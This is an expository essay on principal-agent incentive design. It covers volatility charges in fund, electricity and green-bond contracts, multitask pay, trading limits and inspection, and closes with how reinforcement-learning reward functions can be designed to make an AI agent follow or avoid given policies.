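The coefficient on quadratic variation is about +0.15 in the first row, where the principal pays more when the path is more volatile, and about −0.07 in the last. Cvitanić and colleagues find the same pattern in their graphs: the principal rewards risk at low starting exposures and penalizes it at high ones. They contrast this with the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of fund performance that divides average return by volatility and so normally counts volatility against the manager. If the contract omits quadratic variation, the principal loses 14% of the achievable payoff in the first row, 10% in the last, and less than 2%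 in between.

### Paying households for steadier electricity use

In Aïd and colleagues' model, the electricity producer dislikes erratic consumption, and its best contract is a rebate. The producer pays the household for each unit of consumption below the level at the start of the peak period, and charges it for the quadratic variation of its consumption.

Rebates tempt customers to inflate the baseline from which the producer measures their savings. In 2013, the US energy regulator fined Enerwise $780,000 for manipulating such a rebate programme. The contract in the model removes this temptation with a fixed charge that rises with the baseline, so a household gains nothing by inflating it.

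The charge for volatility is half of ⟨*X*⟩ times a price, and at time *t* the price is

$$h+p\,\big(z(t)-\delta(T-t)\big)^2 .$$

Here *h* is the producer's direct cost of volatility, *p* is its risk aversion, and δ is the value of a unit of energy to the household minus the cost of generating it. The function *z*(*t*) is the rate at which the contract pays for a change in consumption. A risk-neutral household would take on all the risk, making the second term zero and the price equal to *h*. With a risk-averse household, the price is higher than *h* and falls over the peak period. If the producer could dictate the household's efforts and reimburse them, the price would be only *hp*/(*p* + *r*), where *r* is the household's risk aversion, because the producer would no longer have to motivate the household.

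To estimate the effects, Aïd and colleagues used the Low Carbon London trial, which metered 5,567 households. In 2013, about 1,117 of them were on a tariff that rose from 11.76 to 67.2 pence per kilowatt-hour during 69 announced events. After removing incomplete and anomalous records, they kept 250 households on the tariff and 880 others for comparison. The tariff did not reward steady consumption, so they treated it as the best contract without that incentive, and set the household's cost of saving energy so that the model matched the observed average reduction of 40 watts. They then calculated what a charge for volatility would add in an event of five and a half hours.

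| | No charge for volatility | With the charge | Efforts dictated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reduction (watts) | 40.0 | 45.2 | 52.2 |
| Standard deviation of the reduction (watts) | 85.1 | 39.6 | 46.5 |
| Household's cost of effort (pence) | 4.68 | 6.56 | 6.37 |
| Producer's benefit (pence) | 5.40 | 6.21 | 6.76 |

In simulations, the charge cuts the standard deviation by 53% and raises the producer's benefit by 15%, while the household's effort costs 40% more. No household in the trial had such a contract, and Aïd and colleagues call for experiments to test these predictions.

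The weakest input is the household's cost of keeping consumption steady. The trial provided no information about it, so the researchers chose the value that makes the household's total effort most costly. If the cost were much lower, the standard deviation would fall by about 75%, and if it were high enough, the household would make no effort at all. The predicted halving therefore depends on an assumption that the researchers could not check against the data.

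We can also learn little from the calculation about the direct concern with conduct, because with the paper's figures, erratic consumption directly costs the producer less than a thousandth of a penny per household per event. Nearly all of the predicted improvement comes from both parties' dislike of uncertain payments. A producer with many customers may care less about this uncertainty, since the customers' fluctuations partly cancel out, although Aïd and colleagues argue that trials still show considerable variation in the total.

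Quadratic variation is also hard to measure accurately. The trial's meters recorded consumption every half hour, which gives 11 intervals in an event of average length. By the rule of thumb above, the measurement would have a relative error of about 43%, so a household could face a large charge by chance. Aïd and colleagues also doubt that people would understand a charge for squared changes in their consumption. They suggest charging instead for the gap between total consumption during an event and an agreed target, which is easier to explain but ignores how consumption varied within the event.

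A contract can even make conduct worse. Risk-averse households have some reason to keep their consumption steady without a contract. If the producer is nearly risk-neutral and volatility has little direct cost for it, the producer takes on the household's risk under its best contract, and the household stops making an effort to keep its consumption steady.

### Paying an investor to hold green bonds

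Baldacci and Possamaï propose a contract to move the investor towards the government's target for green bonds. The payment depends on the value of the portfolio, the prices of the green bonds and an index of conventional bonds, as well as their quadratic variations and covariations. If the government rewards covariation between the portfolio and a green bond, the investor can earn more by buying that bond, because this makes the portfolio's value move more with the bond's price.

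The data are daily prices from April 2019 to April 2020 for one green French government bond, maturing in 2039, and two conventional ones, maturing in 2025 and 2060. The green bond and the 2060 bond have an estimated correlation of 0.8, so buying the 2060 bond also increases the covariation with the green one. The evidence is therefore much less clear than with two independent assets.

When the government has a high target for green investment, the simulated investor puts most of the money into the green bond but doesn't reach the target. The investor also buys more of the other bonds, and the contract now rewards volatility in the portfolio. The government accepts this because it also wants the portfolio's value to grow.

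Baldacci and Possamaï compared their contract with a tax incentive that pays the investor a fixed rate on the amount held in green bonds. They set the rate so that both schemes led to the same green investment, then simulated each scheme 10,000 times over one year. They report that the portfolio was worth 15% to 20% more on average under their contract. This result also comes from simulation, not from a scheme that any government has tried.

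The comparison matches the schemes on green investment but not on total investment or risk. The tax incentive rewards only green holdings, while the contract also rewards the value of the whole portfolio, so faster portfolio growth under the contract is to be expected. A government would want to know what is left after paying the investor and allowing for the extra risk, and the 15% to 20% gain doesn't measure that. The published parameters are also hard to accept, because the printed formula for the 2060 bond gives a volatility of about −39 at the start of the year, and volatility can't be negative. The size of the reported gain therefore deserves little weight.

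A simpler contract may sometimes do nearly as well. When the government had no green target, removing all the terms for quadratic variation and covariation raised the investor's holdings slightly but changed little else. The government made up for the missing terms by paying a larger share of the portfolio's value. In the example of Cvitanić and colleagues, the principal lost 10% or more from the same omission when the agent started far from the desired holdings, so a principal has to calculate the loss for its own case.

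### Newer methods

Few of these problems have solutions as explicit as the ones above. When Baldacci and Possamaï let the green bond's interest rate vary randomly, they had to solve a four-dimensional equation repeatedly, and used a grid with only ten time steps for the year. Each additional variable multiplies the computation. *DeepPAAC* (2025) replaces the grid with neural networks that learn the principal's value and the best choices together, so it can handle several variables and constraints at once.

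*A new approach to principal–agent problems with volatility control* (Chiusolo and Hubert, 2025) simplifies the theory. A principal who offers a price for quadratic variation needs to know that no other kind of contract would do better. Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi proved this in 2018 using second-order backward stochastic differential equations, a difficult branch of mathematics. The difficulty arises because an agent who can change the volatility can also change which paths are possible.

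Chiusolo and Hubert start from an easier problem, in which the principal dictates the quadratic variation and the agent chooses among the actions that produce it. In the example with two assets, the principal would demand a rate of 25 and let the agent choose among (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 0) and the other actions that produce that rate. Once the quadratic variation is fixed, the agent controls only the drift, so the older and simpler theory applies. The principal can't do worse in this problem than in the original one, because it has an additional power.

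The remaining step is to show that the principal can get the same payoff without that power, by choosing a price that leads the agent to the desired quadratic variation. Chiusolo and Hubert found that this step needs an assumption that the 2018 proof did not state explicitly. They give a counterexample in which the assumption fails and the standard contract may not be optimal. Their own method needs a technical condition that the 2018 approach avoids, though they consider the condition mild.

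A price on risk can fail to get the conduct the principal wants. Suppose an agent can run a project at a risk rate of 10, 20 or 30, at a private cost of 0, 3 or 4, and the principal wants 20. A reward of *y* per unit of risk makes 20 better than 10 only if 10*y* ≥ 3, and better than 30 only if 10*y* ≤ 1. No *y* meets both conditions, just as no bonus could enforce medium effort in the earlier example. But here the principal can see the rate at every moment, and would catch an agent who alternated between 10 and 30 to average 20 at a lower cost. A forcing contract that pays only if the rate stays at 20 therefore gets the agent to choose 20.

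## When pay is not enough: weaker incentives, limits on action and inspection

A forcing contract on risk works because the principal can see the risk rate at every moment. Much of what agents do can't be observed this way. When the principal can't reward the conduct it wants, it can still pay less for the results it can measure, restrict what the agent is able to do, or inspect the agent's work.

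### Paying less for what can be measured

Critics of paying teachers by test scores fear that teachers will drop whatever the tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this worry into a model. The agent divides effort between two tasks. The principal has a noisy measure of the first, such as teaching basic skills, and no measure at all of the second. Pay is a fixed sum plus *b*₁ for each unit of measured performance, and the best rate is

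$$b_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r s^2\,\big(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\big)}.$$

- *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of effort on each task.
- *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ show how quickly further effort on each task becomes more costly to the agent.
- *C*₁₂ shows how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other.
- *r* is the agent's risk aversion and *s*² the variance of the noise in the measure.

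Suppose *B*₁ = 10, *C*₁₁ = *C*₂₂ = 1 and *rs*² = 1. If the tasks don't compete for the agent's effort, *C*₁₂ is zero and the best rate is 5, however much the principal values the second task. If *C*₁₂ = 0.5, the best rate is 3.43 when *B*₂ = 8 and zero when *B*₂ = 20.

With *C*₁₂ = 0.5, raising the rate by 1 gets 1.33 more units of the first task and 0.67 fewer of the second. At *B*₂ = 20, the principal gains 13.3 from the first task and loses 13.3 from the second, so a bonus only adds effort and risk that the principal has to compensate the agent for. A principal who overlooked the second task would set a rate of 5.71. At *B*₂ = 20, that rate would leave the two parties together 38 worse off than a fixed wage would. At *B*₂ = 8, it would leave them 7.6 better off than a fixed wage, compared with 13.7 at the best rate.

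The formula assumes that the agent does some of the second task without a bonus. At a bonus rate of 3.43, the agent does about 2.3 units less of it than under a fixed wage, so the formula requires the agent to do at least that much under a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this assumption is reasonable because people don't dislike all work and will do some for a fixed wage.

Their model also allows for an agent who manipulates the measure. Suppose a unit of some shortcut raises measured performance as much as a unit of honest effort and costs the agent the same, but harms the principal by 8. If the other numbers are unchanged and the two activities don't compete, the best rate falls from 5 to 0.67, because raising the rate increases both activities equally. If the harm is 10 or more, the principal should offer no bonus.

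The case for a fixed wage is strongest when the agent has a single pool of attention to divide between tasks. A builder remodelling a house can spend an hour on finishing sooner or on getting the details right, but the owner can measure only speed. Even the smallest bonus for speed then draws all of the builder's attention to it. If a job done without any care is worthless to the owner, the best contract has no bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why home remodelling contracts rarely reward punctuality while commercial construction contracts often do, since commercial buyers can specify and check quality. They acknowledge that the reason could instead be that homeowners keep changing the plans, which would cancel any deadline.

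If the tasks can be separated, the principal can give the measurable ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weaker incentives. This doesn't help when the same piece of work requires both speed and care.

### Forbidding what competes with the work

An employer can also get more of an unrewarded task done by forbidding other activities that take up the worker's time. Forbidding an activity is often easier than rationing it. An office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls, but would struggle to limit them to 2% of working hours.

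Suppose an hour of an agent's attention is worth $10 to the employer, and the agent's private business is worth 14*t* − *t*² dollars to the agent if the agent spends *t* hours a week on it. The agent works on the business until another hour would bring in less than the employer pays for an hour's results.

At a rate of $8, the agent spends 3 hours on private business. Those hours are worth $33 to the agent and displace work worth $30, so the employer should allow them and take part of the gain by lowering the fixed wage. At a rate of $2, the agent spends 6 hours on private business, which are worth $48 to the agent but displace work worth $60. The employer should then forbid private business, even though the first two hours are worth more than the work they displace. Forbidding it becomes the better choice once the rate falls below $6.

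Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that responsibility and authority should go together. When performance is hard to measure, the employer ties less pay to it and puts more limits on what the employee may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why bureaucracies have rigid rules.

That conclusion depends on the employer objecting only to the lost time. Suppose each hour of the private business also harms the employer directly, perhaps because the business serves a competitor. At a rate of $10, where the agent receives the full value of the work, the agent still spends 2 hours on the business. Those hours are worth $24 and displace $20 of work, a net gain of $2 an hour, so a ban is justified if the harm is greater than that. A principal who cares about conduct may therefore need to restrict even an agent who bears all the financial consequences.

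### Choosing the permitted actions without payments

In some relationships the principal can't adjust pay at all. A legislature doesn't pay an agency by the decision, and a head office may have no say over a division manager's salary. The principal can still choose a set *D* of permitted actions and let the agent pick from it. As *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) sets it out, the problem is

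$$\max_{D}\;E\big[u_P(y^*(\theta),\theta)\big],$$

where θ is something only the agent knows, such as market conditions, and *y*\*(θ) is the agent's favourite action in *D* when θ is true. The problem goes back to Holmström. The principal's utility *u*<sub>P</sub> depends directly on what the agent does, and the principal gives some freedom only because the agent is better informed.

Suppose the right fraction of a fund's wealth to hold in a risky asset is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager knows the right fraction but always wants to hold 0.2 more. The board's loss is the square of the difference between the fraction held and the right fraction.

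With full freedom, the manager is always 0.2 too high and the loss is 0.040. With no freedom, the board fixes the holding at 0.5 and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. Under a cap of 0.8, the manager overshoots by 0.2 whenever the right fraction is below 0.6, and otherwise holds 0.8:

$$0.6\times0.2^2+\int_{0.6}^{1}(\theta-0.8)^2\,d\theta=0.024+0.0053\approx0.029.$$

No other cap gives a smaller loss. Raising the cap to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.031, and lowering it to 0.6 increases the loss to 0.040, as large as with no cap.

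The best cap, 0.8, is sometimes too low for both the board and the manager, such as when the right fraction is 0.95. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the principal should still enforce the cap because an agent allowed to exceed it would do so too often. The board could make exceptions only if it knew the right fraction, and then it would not need the manager's judgement.

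If the manager wants *b* more than the right amount, with *b* up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − *b* and the loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. At *b* = 0.5 the loss reaches 1/12, so the manager's knowledge no longer helps the board. In other settings, the best set of permitted choices may have gaps. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out which sets are best in general and found that an unbroken range is enough when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

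A principal with two decisions to delegate can do better by linking them. Suppose a manager oversees two such holdings, whose right fractions are independent of each other, and wants 2/3 too much of each. Neither decision is worth delegating on its own, and fixing both fractions at 0.5 gives a total loss of 0.167. If the board instead requires the fractions to sum to 1 and lets the manager choose the split, the loss is half as large. The manager's bias is the same for both holdings, so it doesn't distort the split.

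A set of permitted actions is useful only if the agent has to stay within it. The principal must be able to block a forbidden action, or at least recognise one, but it doesn't need to know θ.

### Trading limits in fund contracts

The board that forbids an asset would have a much easier task if it could block trades, for example by having the bank that holds the fund's assets refuse to settle any purchase of the forbidden one. It could then go back to the simplest contract, a fixed sum plus a multiple of the investor's utility of final wealth. A risk-neutral manager would keep 75% of the fund in the permitted asset, including after deposits. If that asset's expected return were 7% instead of the 6% the board assumed, the manager would hold 87.5%, the share the board would have chosen had it known. With the contract based on final prices, a mistake of one percentage point about the forbidden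 asset led the manager to buy it. The simplest contract still doesn't guarantee limited liability.

Trading limits also help investors who care only about money. Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2009), in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, studied a manager who can work harder to get better information about the market. Effort raises the chance that the manager's private signal is informative, but the manager can't tell whether it is. Both parties have logarithmic utility. If the investor can't see the effort but can see how the manager uses the signal, the best fee is

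$$\text{fee}=m\,\big[R_P+k\,(R_P-R_B)\big],$$

where *R*<sub>P</sub> is the return on the best portfolio given the signal, *R*<sub>B</sub> is the return on a benchmark that ignores the signal, and *m* and *k* are constants. The bonus for beating the benchmark exposes the manager more heavily to the quality of the signal, so the manager has more reason to work on it.

Without trading limits, the manager can cancel the bonus. Suppose *k* = 1 and the manager puts only half of the fund in the best portfolio and the other half in the benchmark. The fund returns the average of *R*<sub>P</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, and the fee becomes

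$$m\Big[\tfrac12(R_P+R_B)+\tfrac12(R_P-R_B)\Big]=m\,R_P.$$

A plain share of the fund would have paid the same, so the extra incentive has disappeared and the investor has a fund that only half reflects the manager's information. The contract must therefore specify both the fee and which portfolios the manager may hold.

In one numerical example, an investor with $100 who hires the manager does as well as an uninformed investor would do alone with $104.20, provided the contract can dictate everything. That equivalent amount falls to $101.50 if effort is hidden, and to $100.60 if the signal is hidden too. In the last case, the investor offers a menu of portfolios, each with its own fee, and has to pay extra for bold choices because the manager would otherwise choose cautiously. Dybvig and colleagues note that real mandates also contain many restrictions, though not necessarily the ones their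 model predicts.

Some restrictions are set by law, such as the rule that US mutual funds may borrow at most one dollar for every two dollars of their own assets (Chambers' *Investment Funds 2025*, 2025). Funds impose others on themselves, but these have become less common. InvestmentNews' *Complex strategies lead to lower returns* (2017), citing work by Paul Calluzzo, Fabio Moneta and Selim Topaloglu, reports that 25.7% of US stock funds were allowed to borrow, sell short and trade options in 1999. By 2015, 62.6% were allowed to do all three.

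It is harder to establish whether investors gain from restrictions. Almazan, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Why constrain your mutual fund manager?*, studied US stock funds from 1994 to 2000 and found that funds with many restrictions and funds with few had similar risk-adjusted returns. They take this as a sign that each fund adopts the limits that suit it. Restrictions were more common where more of the directors were insiders, as one would expect if limits make up for weak oversight. But they were also more common in funds run by teams, whose members can watch each other.

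Later studies are less favourable to giving fund managers freedom. *Complex Instruments Have Increased Risk and Reduced Performance at Mutual Funds* (Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu, 2025) found that funds allowed to use derivatives, borrowing and illiquid assets took more risk and performed worse, especially in market downturns. This could be because weak funds seek more freedom. *Investment Restrictions and Fund Performance* (Clifford, Fulkerson and colleagues, 2014) found no benefit when funds changed their contracts to resemble those of hedge funds.

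Like the cap of 0.8, other limits can bind at the wrong time. A US tax rule restricts how much of a fund can be in large positions. The Becker Friedman Institute describes research showing that funds close to this limit trim their biggest holdings. *Regulatory Limits on the Concentration of Mutual Fund Portfolios*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in 2023–24 the stocks that constrained funds held in large positions beat comparable stocks by 2.3% over the next six months. This suggests the funds had been selling shares worth keeping.

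### What people do when pay rewards one result

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the model on 126 workers in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and satellite navigation devices. The workers did simple jobs such as packaging. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but checked at most 5% of the units for quality and didn't record who had made them.

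After a baseline period, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target averaged 24% above normal output, and bonuses came to about 40% of base pay. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked every unit, so the workers had no reason to think anyone was watching quality more closely.

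| | Baseline | Encouraging letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, compared with baseline | – | +9.4% | +25.6% |
| Defects, as a share of possible defects | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

Hong and colleagues estimate that, compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Defects were rare to begin with, so output minus defects still rose, and the bonus would probably suit a factory that loses only the defective unit. A rough calculation from the averages, assuming at most one defect per unit, gives about 23 extra units for each extra defect. A principal who would give up more than 23 good units to avoid one bad one should not have offered the bonus, even before counting its cost.

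Nearly all of the effect came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29.0% and whose defect rate nearly doubled. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. The version Hong and colleagues published in 2018 reports the same contrast. The factories had chosen their own pay systems and the jobs differed, so this contrast is weaker evidence than the overall effect of the bonuses, which were randomly assigned. The experiment was also short, with nine sessions that typically lasted three days each.

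Earlier studies had mostly found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues attribute this to managers in those studies usually being able to see the quality, even if they didn't pay for it. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories rewarded quantity in jobs whose quality was visible to managers, and quality didn't suffer. The jobs may have differed in other ways too, but this suggests that inspection can protect quality without a formal penalty.

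The factory workers became careless, but they did nothing forbidden. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students answers to a statewide test to improve her or his own performance rating. In a corporate case, the US energy regulator fined Enerwise over its rebate programme. Neither case shows how often such pay leads to cheating, but both involve the kind of shortcut that reduced the best rate from 5 to 0.67, one that raises the measured result just as honest work would. A school could pay teachers less for test scores, but that would also reduce the reward for honest teaching. Keeping the answers from teachers until the test would prevent the leak without reducing that reward.

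### Choosing between pay, limits and inspection

| Instrument | Conditions that favour it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pay for results | The measure covers most of what the principal values, and forbidden conduct doesn't improve it | Risk for the agent, and neglect of anything unmeasured |
| Weak or fixed pay | Important work goes unmeasured and competes with measured work, and the agent does a fair amount without a bonus | Less effort |
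| Limits on action | The principal can describe the bad conduct in advance and block it or reliably spot it, and the conduct is rarely justified | Good actions that the limit rules out |
| Inspection | Whether conduct is acceptable depends on circumstances, and an inspector can tell good from bad afterwards | The inspections, plus high pay if they often miss |

Tying pay less closely to results helps only when pay is causing the bad conduct. The fund manager buys the forbidden asset because it raises the fee. A flat fee would remove that reason, but also any reason to manage the fund well. If a manager has a private motive, such as a friend at the company that issues the asset, a flat fee makes matters worse, because the manager can help the friend without losing any pay.

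The choice between a limit and inspection depends largely on how often the conduct is justified. Dealing with a sanctioned company is almost never justified, so a ban loses very little. An unusually large position may be reckless or the manager's best idea, and a cap blocks both. An inspector can ask for the manager's reasoning but needs enough expertise to judge it. Inspecting individual steps, as AI developers do when they give a model feedback on each step of its work, makes each judgement easier but requires many more judgements.

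The value of blocking a shortcut also depends on how often inspectors catch it. In the earlier example with flags, when inspectors catch only 20% of shortcuts and the harm is large, making the shortcut impossible is worth up to 2.2 to the principal. When they catch 60%, blocking it saves only the cost of the inspections.

Most principals will need to combine pay, limits on action and inspection. The fund's board could have the bank block the forbidden asset and pay the manager according to the investor's utility. The manager could then still use better information about everything else. But a block on one asset doesn't stop the manager from buying a derivative that tracks its price. The board could prohibit derivatives and give up their legitimate uses, or allow them and have someone review the positions. If the fund seldom needs derivatives, prohibiting them costs less than reviewing them.

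## Designing rewards that make an AI agent follow a given policy

A developer training an AI agent often has evidence that the fund's board lacked. In a simulator, the developer can record and score every action the agent takes. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the agent by trial and error. The theory assumes only that training produces an agent whose behaviour maximises the score, whether or not the agent wants reward as a person wants money.

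The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) gives the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, regardless of what happened earlier. The agent maximises its expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ less than 1.

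### Reward in place of pay

Let *d*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected total score is the sum of these counts times the rewards. A target policy π\* is therefore optimal if

$$\sum_{s,a}\big[d^{\pi^*}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\,R(s,a)\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every other policy }\pi.$$

This is the inequality from the enforceability test, with rewards in place of payments, visit counts in place of probabilities, and no private costs. As with the fund's contract, the designer starts with the conduct it wants and works back to the rule.

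Here the inequality always has a useful solution, because the developer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action matches the target policy and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that picks one definite action in each state, there is a reward function that makes it optimal.

The reward must be able to depend on the agent's actions. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, give an example with two states, in each of which the agent can stay or move to the other. Suppose the designer wants the agent always to stay, but can base the reward only on the agent's current state. Staying in the first state is strictly better only if that state is worth more than the second, and staying in the second only if the second is worth more, so no reward makes staying strictly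 better in both. Like pay based only on output, a reward based only on states may fail to make the agent act as the designer wants.

Rewarding an agent each time its action matches the policy is rarely practical, because a developer who could name the right action in every state could program the agent to take it. Developers use rewards when they know part of what they want, such as which actions to forbid, and need the agent to work out the rest.

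### Steering an agent that has other motives

The agent may already be maximising something else, as a customer or an employee does. Zhang and Parkes call the problem of redirecting such an agent policy teaching. The principal adds an incentive of zero or more to each state, and the agent maximises its own reward plus the incentive. The right side of the inequality is no longer zero, because the incentive has to make up for the reward the agent loses by following the target policy. If the principal knows the agent's own reward, a linear program finds the smallest incentive that induces a given policy or shows that none exists within the budget.

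That is Grossman and Hart's first step, finding the least pay that will induce each action. The second step, choosing which action to induce, is much harder here. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, consider a principal who has a limited budget and whose payoff depends on the agent's conduct. Suppose the agent will do three chores only if the principal covers their costs of 2, 3 and 4, and the chores are worth 3, 4 and 8 to the principal. With a budget of 5, the principal should pay for the third chore alone, which is worth 8, instead of the first two, which are worth 7 together. With 30 chores, the principal has over a billion combinations to choose from.

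This is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. Nobody has found a method that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Because the problem is NP-hard, such a method would do the same for a huge class of other problems.

The principal may also not know what the agent wants. In Zhang and Parkes's procedure, the principal guesses the agent's reward function and offers an incentive that would make the agent follow the desired policy if the guess were right. If the agent does something else, the principal rules out every reward function inconsistent with that behaviour and guesses again. The procedure assumes that the agent responds to each offer on its merits and doesn't misbehave to get a better one later.

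How much harder this makes the problem depends on the setting:

- Reddi and Brunskill (2012), in *Incentive Decision Processes*, give the example of a landlord who pays a tenant's heating bill and can offer money for a lower thermostat setting. If there is only one alternative setting, each acceptance or refusal narrows the range that contains the tenant's lowest price, and the landlord can calculate the best sequence of offers efficiently.
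- Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, study a principal with no budget limit who wants to lead an agent to certain states as cheaply as possible. When the principal knows the agent's motives, it can solve the problem in polynomial time. When it knows only a list of possible motives and guards against the worst case, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as hard as NP-hard. It becomes easy again if one type of agent always demands more than the others, because the principal can plan for that type.

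### The smallest change that rules out forbidden actions

A board with a ban doesn't need one particular policy. It will accept any policy that avoids the forbidden actions, and would like the most profitable of them. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, start from an existing reward function *R̄* and look for a replacement *R* that solves

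$$\min_R\ \max_{\pi\in \mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)}\ \|\bar R-R\|-\lambda\,\rho(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)\subseteq\Pi^{\mathrm{adm}}.$$

The first term measures the size of the change in reward as the square root of the summed squared changes. ρ(π) is the policy's average score under the original reward, and λ is the weight on that performance. OPT<sub>ε</sub>(*R*) contains every policy that scores within ε of the best under the new reward, and the constraint requires all of them to be admissible. The margin ε protects the designer if the agent settles on a policy slightly worse than the best.

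Suppose ε = 1 and there is a single state, in which an AI agent can buy the forbidden asset, buy the permitted one or hold cash. The designed reward for buying the permitted asset must be at least 1 higher than the reward for buying the forbidden one.

| Action | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the forbidden asset | 10 | 7.5 |
| Buy the permitted asset | 6 | 8.5 |
| Hold cash | 2 | 2 |

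The change has a size of √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5. Cutting the forbidden reward to 5 or raising the permitted one to 11 would also work, but each of those changes has a size of 5. If a second forbidden asset had a reward of 9, the best solution would cut both forbidden rewards to 8 and raise the permitted one to 9. Raising the permitted reward helps against every forbidden action at once, so the best solution relies on it more as the number of forbidden actions grows.

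The calculation is this easy only when actions don't affect which state comes next. Banihashem and colleagues prove that in the general case, even approximating the solution is NP-hard, whether or not the designer considers performance. The number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and any of them could be the one that requires the smallest change to the rewards.

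This hardness applies to finding the *smallest* change to the rewards. A designer who only needs a change that works can pick one admissible policy and reward its actions. Banihashem and colleagues use that approach as a baseline and improve on it with a search method. In one of their simulated grids, the agent earns extra reward for walking on grass that the designer wants to preserve. Inducing the best path that avoids the grass scores 9.46 on their objective, where lower is better. The search method scores 7.92 by sending the agent to a different goal, which gives less original reward but takes a smaller change. In another grid, which has a cliff edge, a method that chose actions mainly because they took little change to induce left the agent moving back and forth between the starting square and the one below it, so it stayed away from the cliff but never reached the goal.

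The size of the change to the reward may not matter to an AI developer, since a larger number in a reward function is no harder to write. It matters when the incentives cost money or when something else depends on the original reward.

A policy in this model also counts as admissible if it would take forbidden actions only in states it never reaches. The fund had this problem because deposits could bring it to a level of wealth that nobody had planned for.

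### What a state-by-state reward cannot express

Suppose a fund's board wants an AI agent to vote the fund's shares the same way at two companies' meetings, either for both proposals or against both. Each meeting is a separate state, and the agent's vote doesn't affect which meeting comes next. This example is adapted from one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), where the only acceptable policies take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns that example into this one.

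Write F for a vote in favour and A for a vote against, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two meetings. These are the same for every policy, so a policy that votes *x* at the first meeting and *y* at the second has the value

$$V(xy)=m_1R(1,x)+m_2R(2,y).$$

Adding up the values in pairs gives

$$V(FF)+V(AA)=V(FA)+V(AF),$$

because each side contains the same four rewards. Suppose that FF and AA are both optimal, with a value of *M*. The two split policies then have a combined value of 2*M*, and since neither can exceed *M*, each must equal *M*. Every reward function that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore makes the split policies optimal too.

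Letting the two consistent policies have different values doesn't help. If both were better than both split policies, the left side would be greater than the right.

The board can still get consistent votes by rewarding votes in favour at both meetings, which makes FF the only optimal policy. But it then has to decide how to vote before the agent has looked at the proposals. With this kind of reward, the board can't require consistency and also leave the choice to the agent.

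Abel and colleagues provide a linear program that finds a suitable reward function for a set of acceptable policies or shows that none exists. It only needs to compare the acceptable policies with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. They ran it on random sets of policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and nearly always found that some sets had no suitable reward. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

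They also show that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both, so the designer needs to know where the agent will operate. They show, too, that no reward function can make one policy better than another from the starting state if the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, an example that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) revisits. Starting some training runs in that state would let the reward distinguish the two policies. For the fund, this would mean training the agent from many different levels of wealth.

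### What memory and constraints add

The reward couldn't rule out split votes because the reward for the second vote couldn't depend on the first. If the state at the second meeting also records the first vote, the designer can give 1 for a second vote that matches the first and 0 for any other. The matching pairs, FF and AA, then earn 1 in each round, and the split pairs, FA and AF, earn nothing.

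Memory also lets a reward express dislike of risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. A sum of rewards can't in general reproduce this preference. But if the state includes a running total, the designer can withhold reward until the end and then give the square root of the total. The sure 5 is then worth 2.24, and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average. The investor's utility of final wealth works the same way, because the fund's wealth is already part of the state.

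The drawback is that recording the last 20 votes multiplies the number of states by about a million, and the agent has to learn what to do in each one. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

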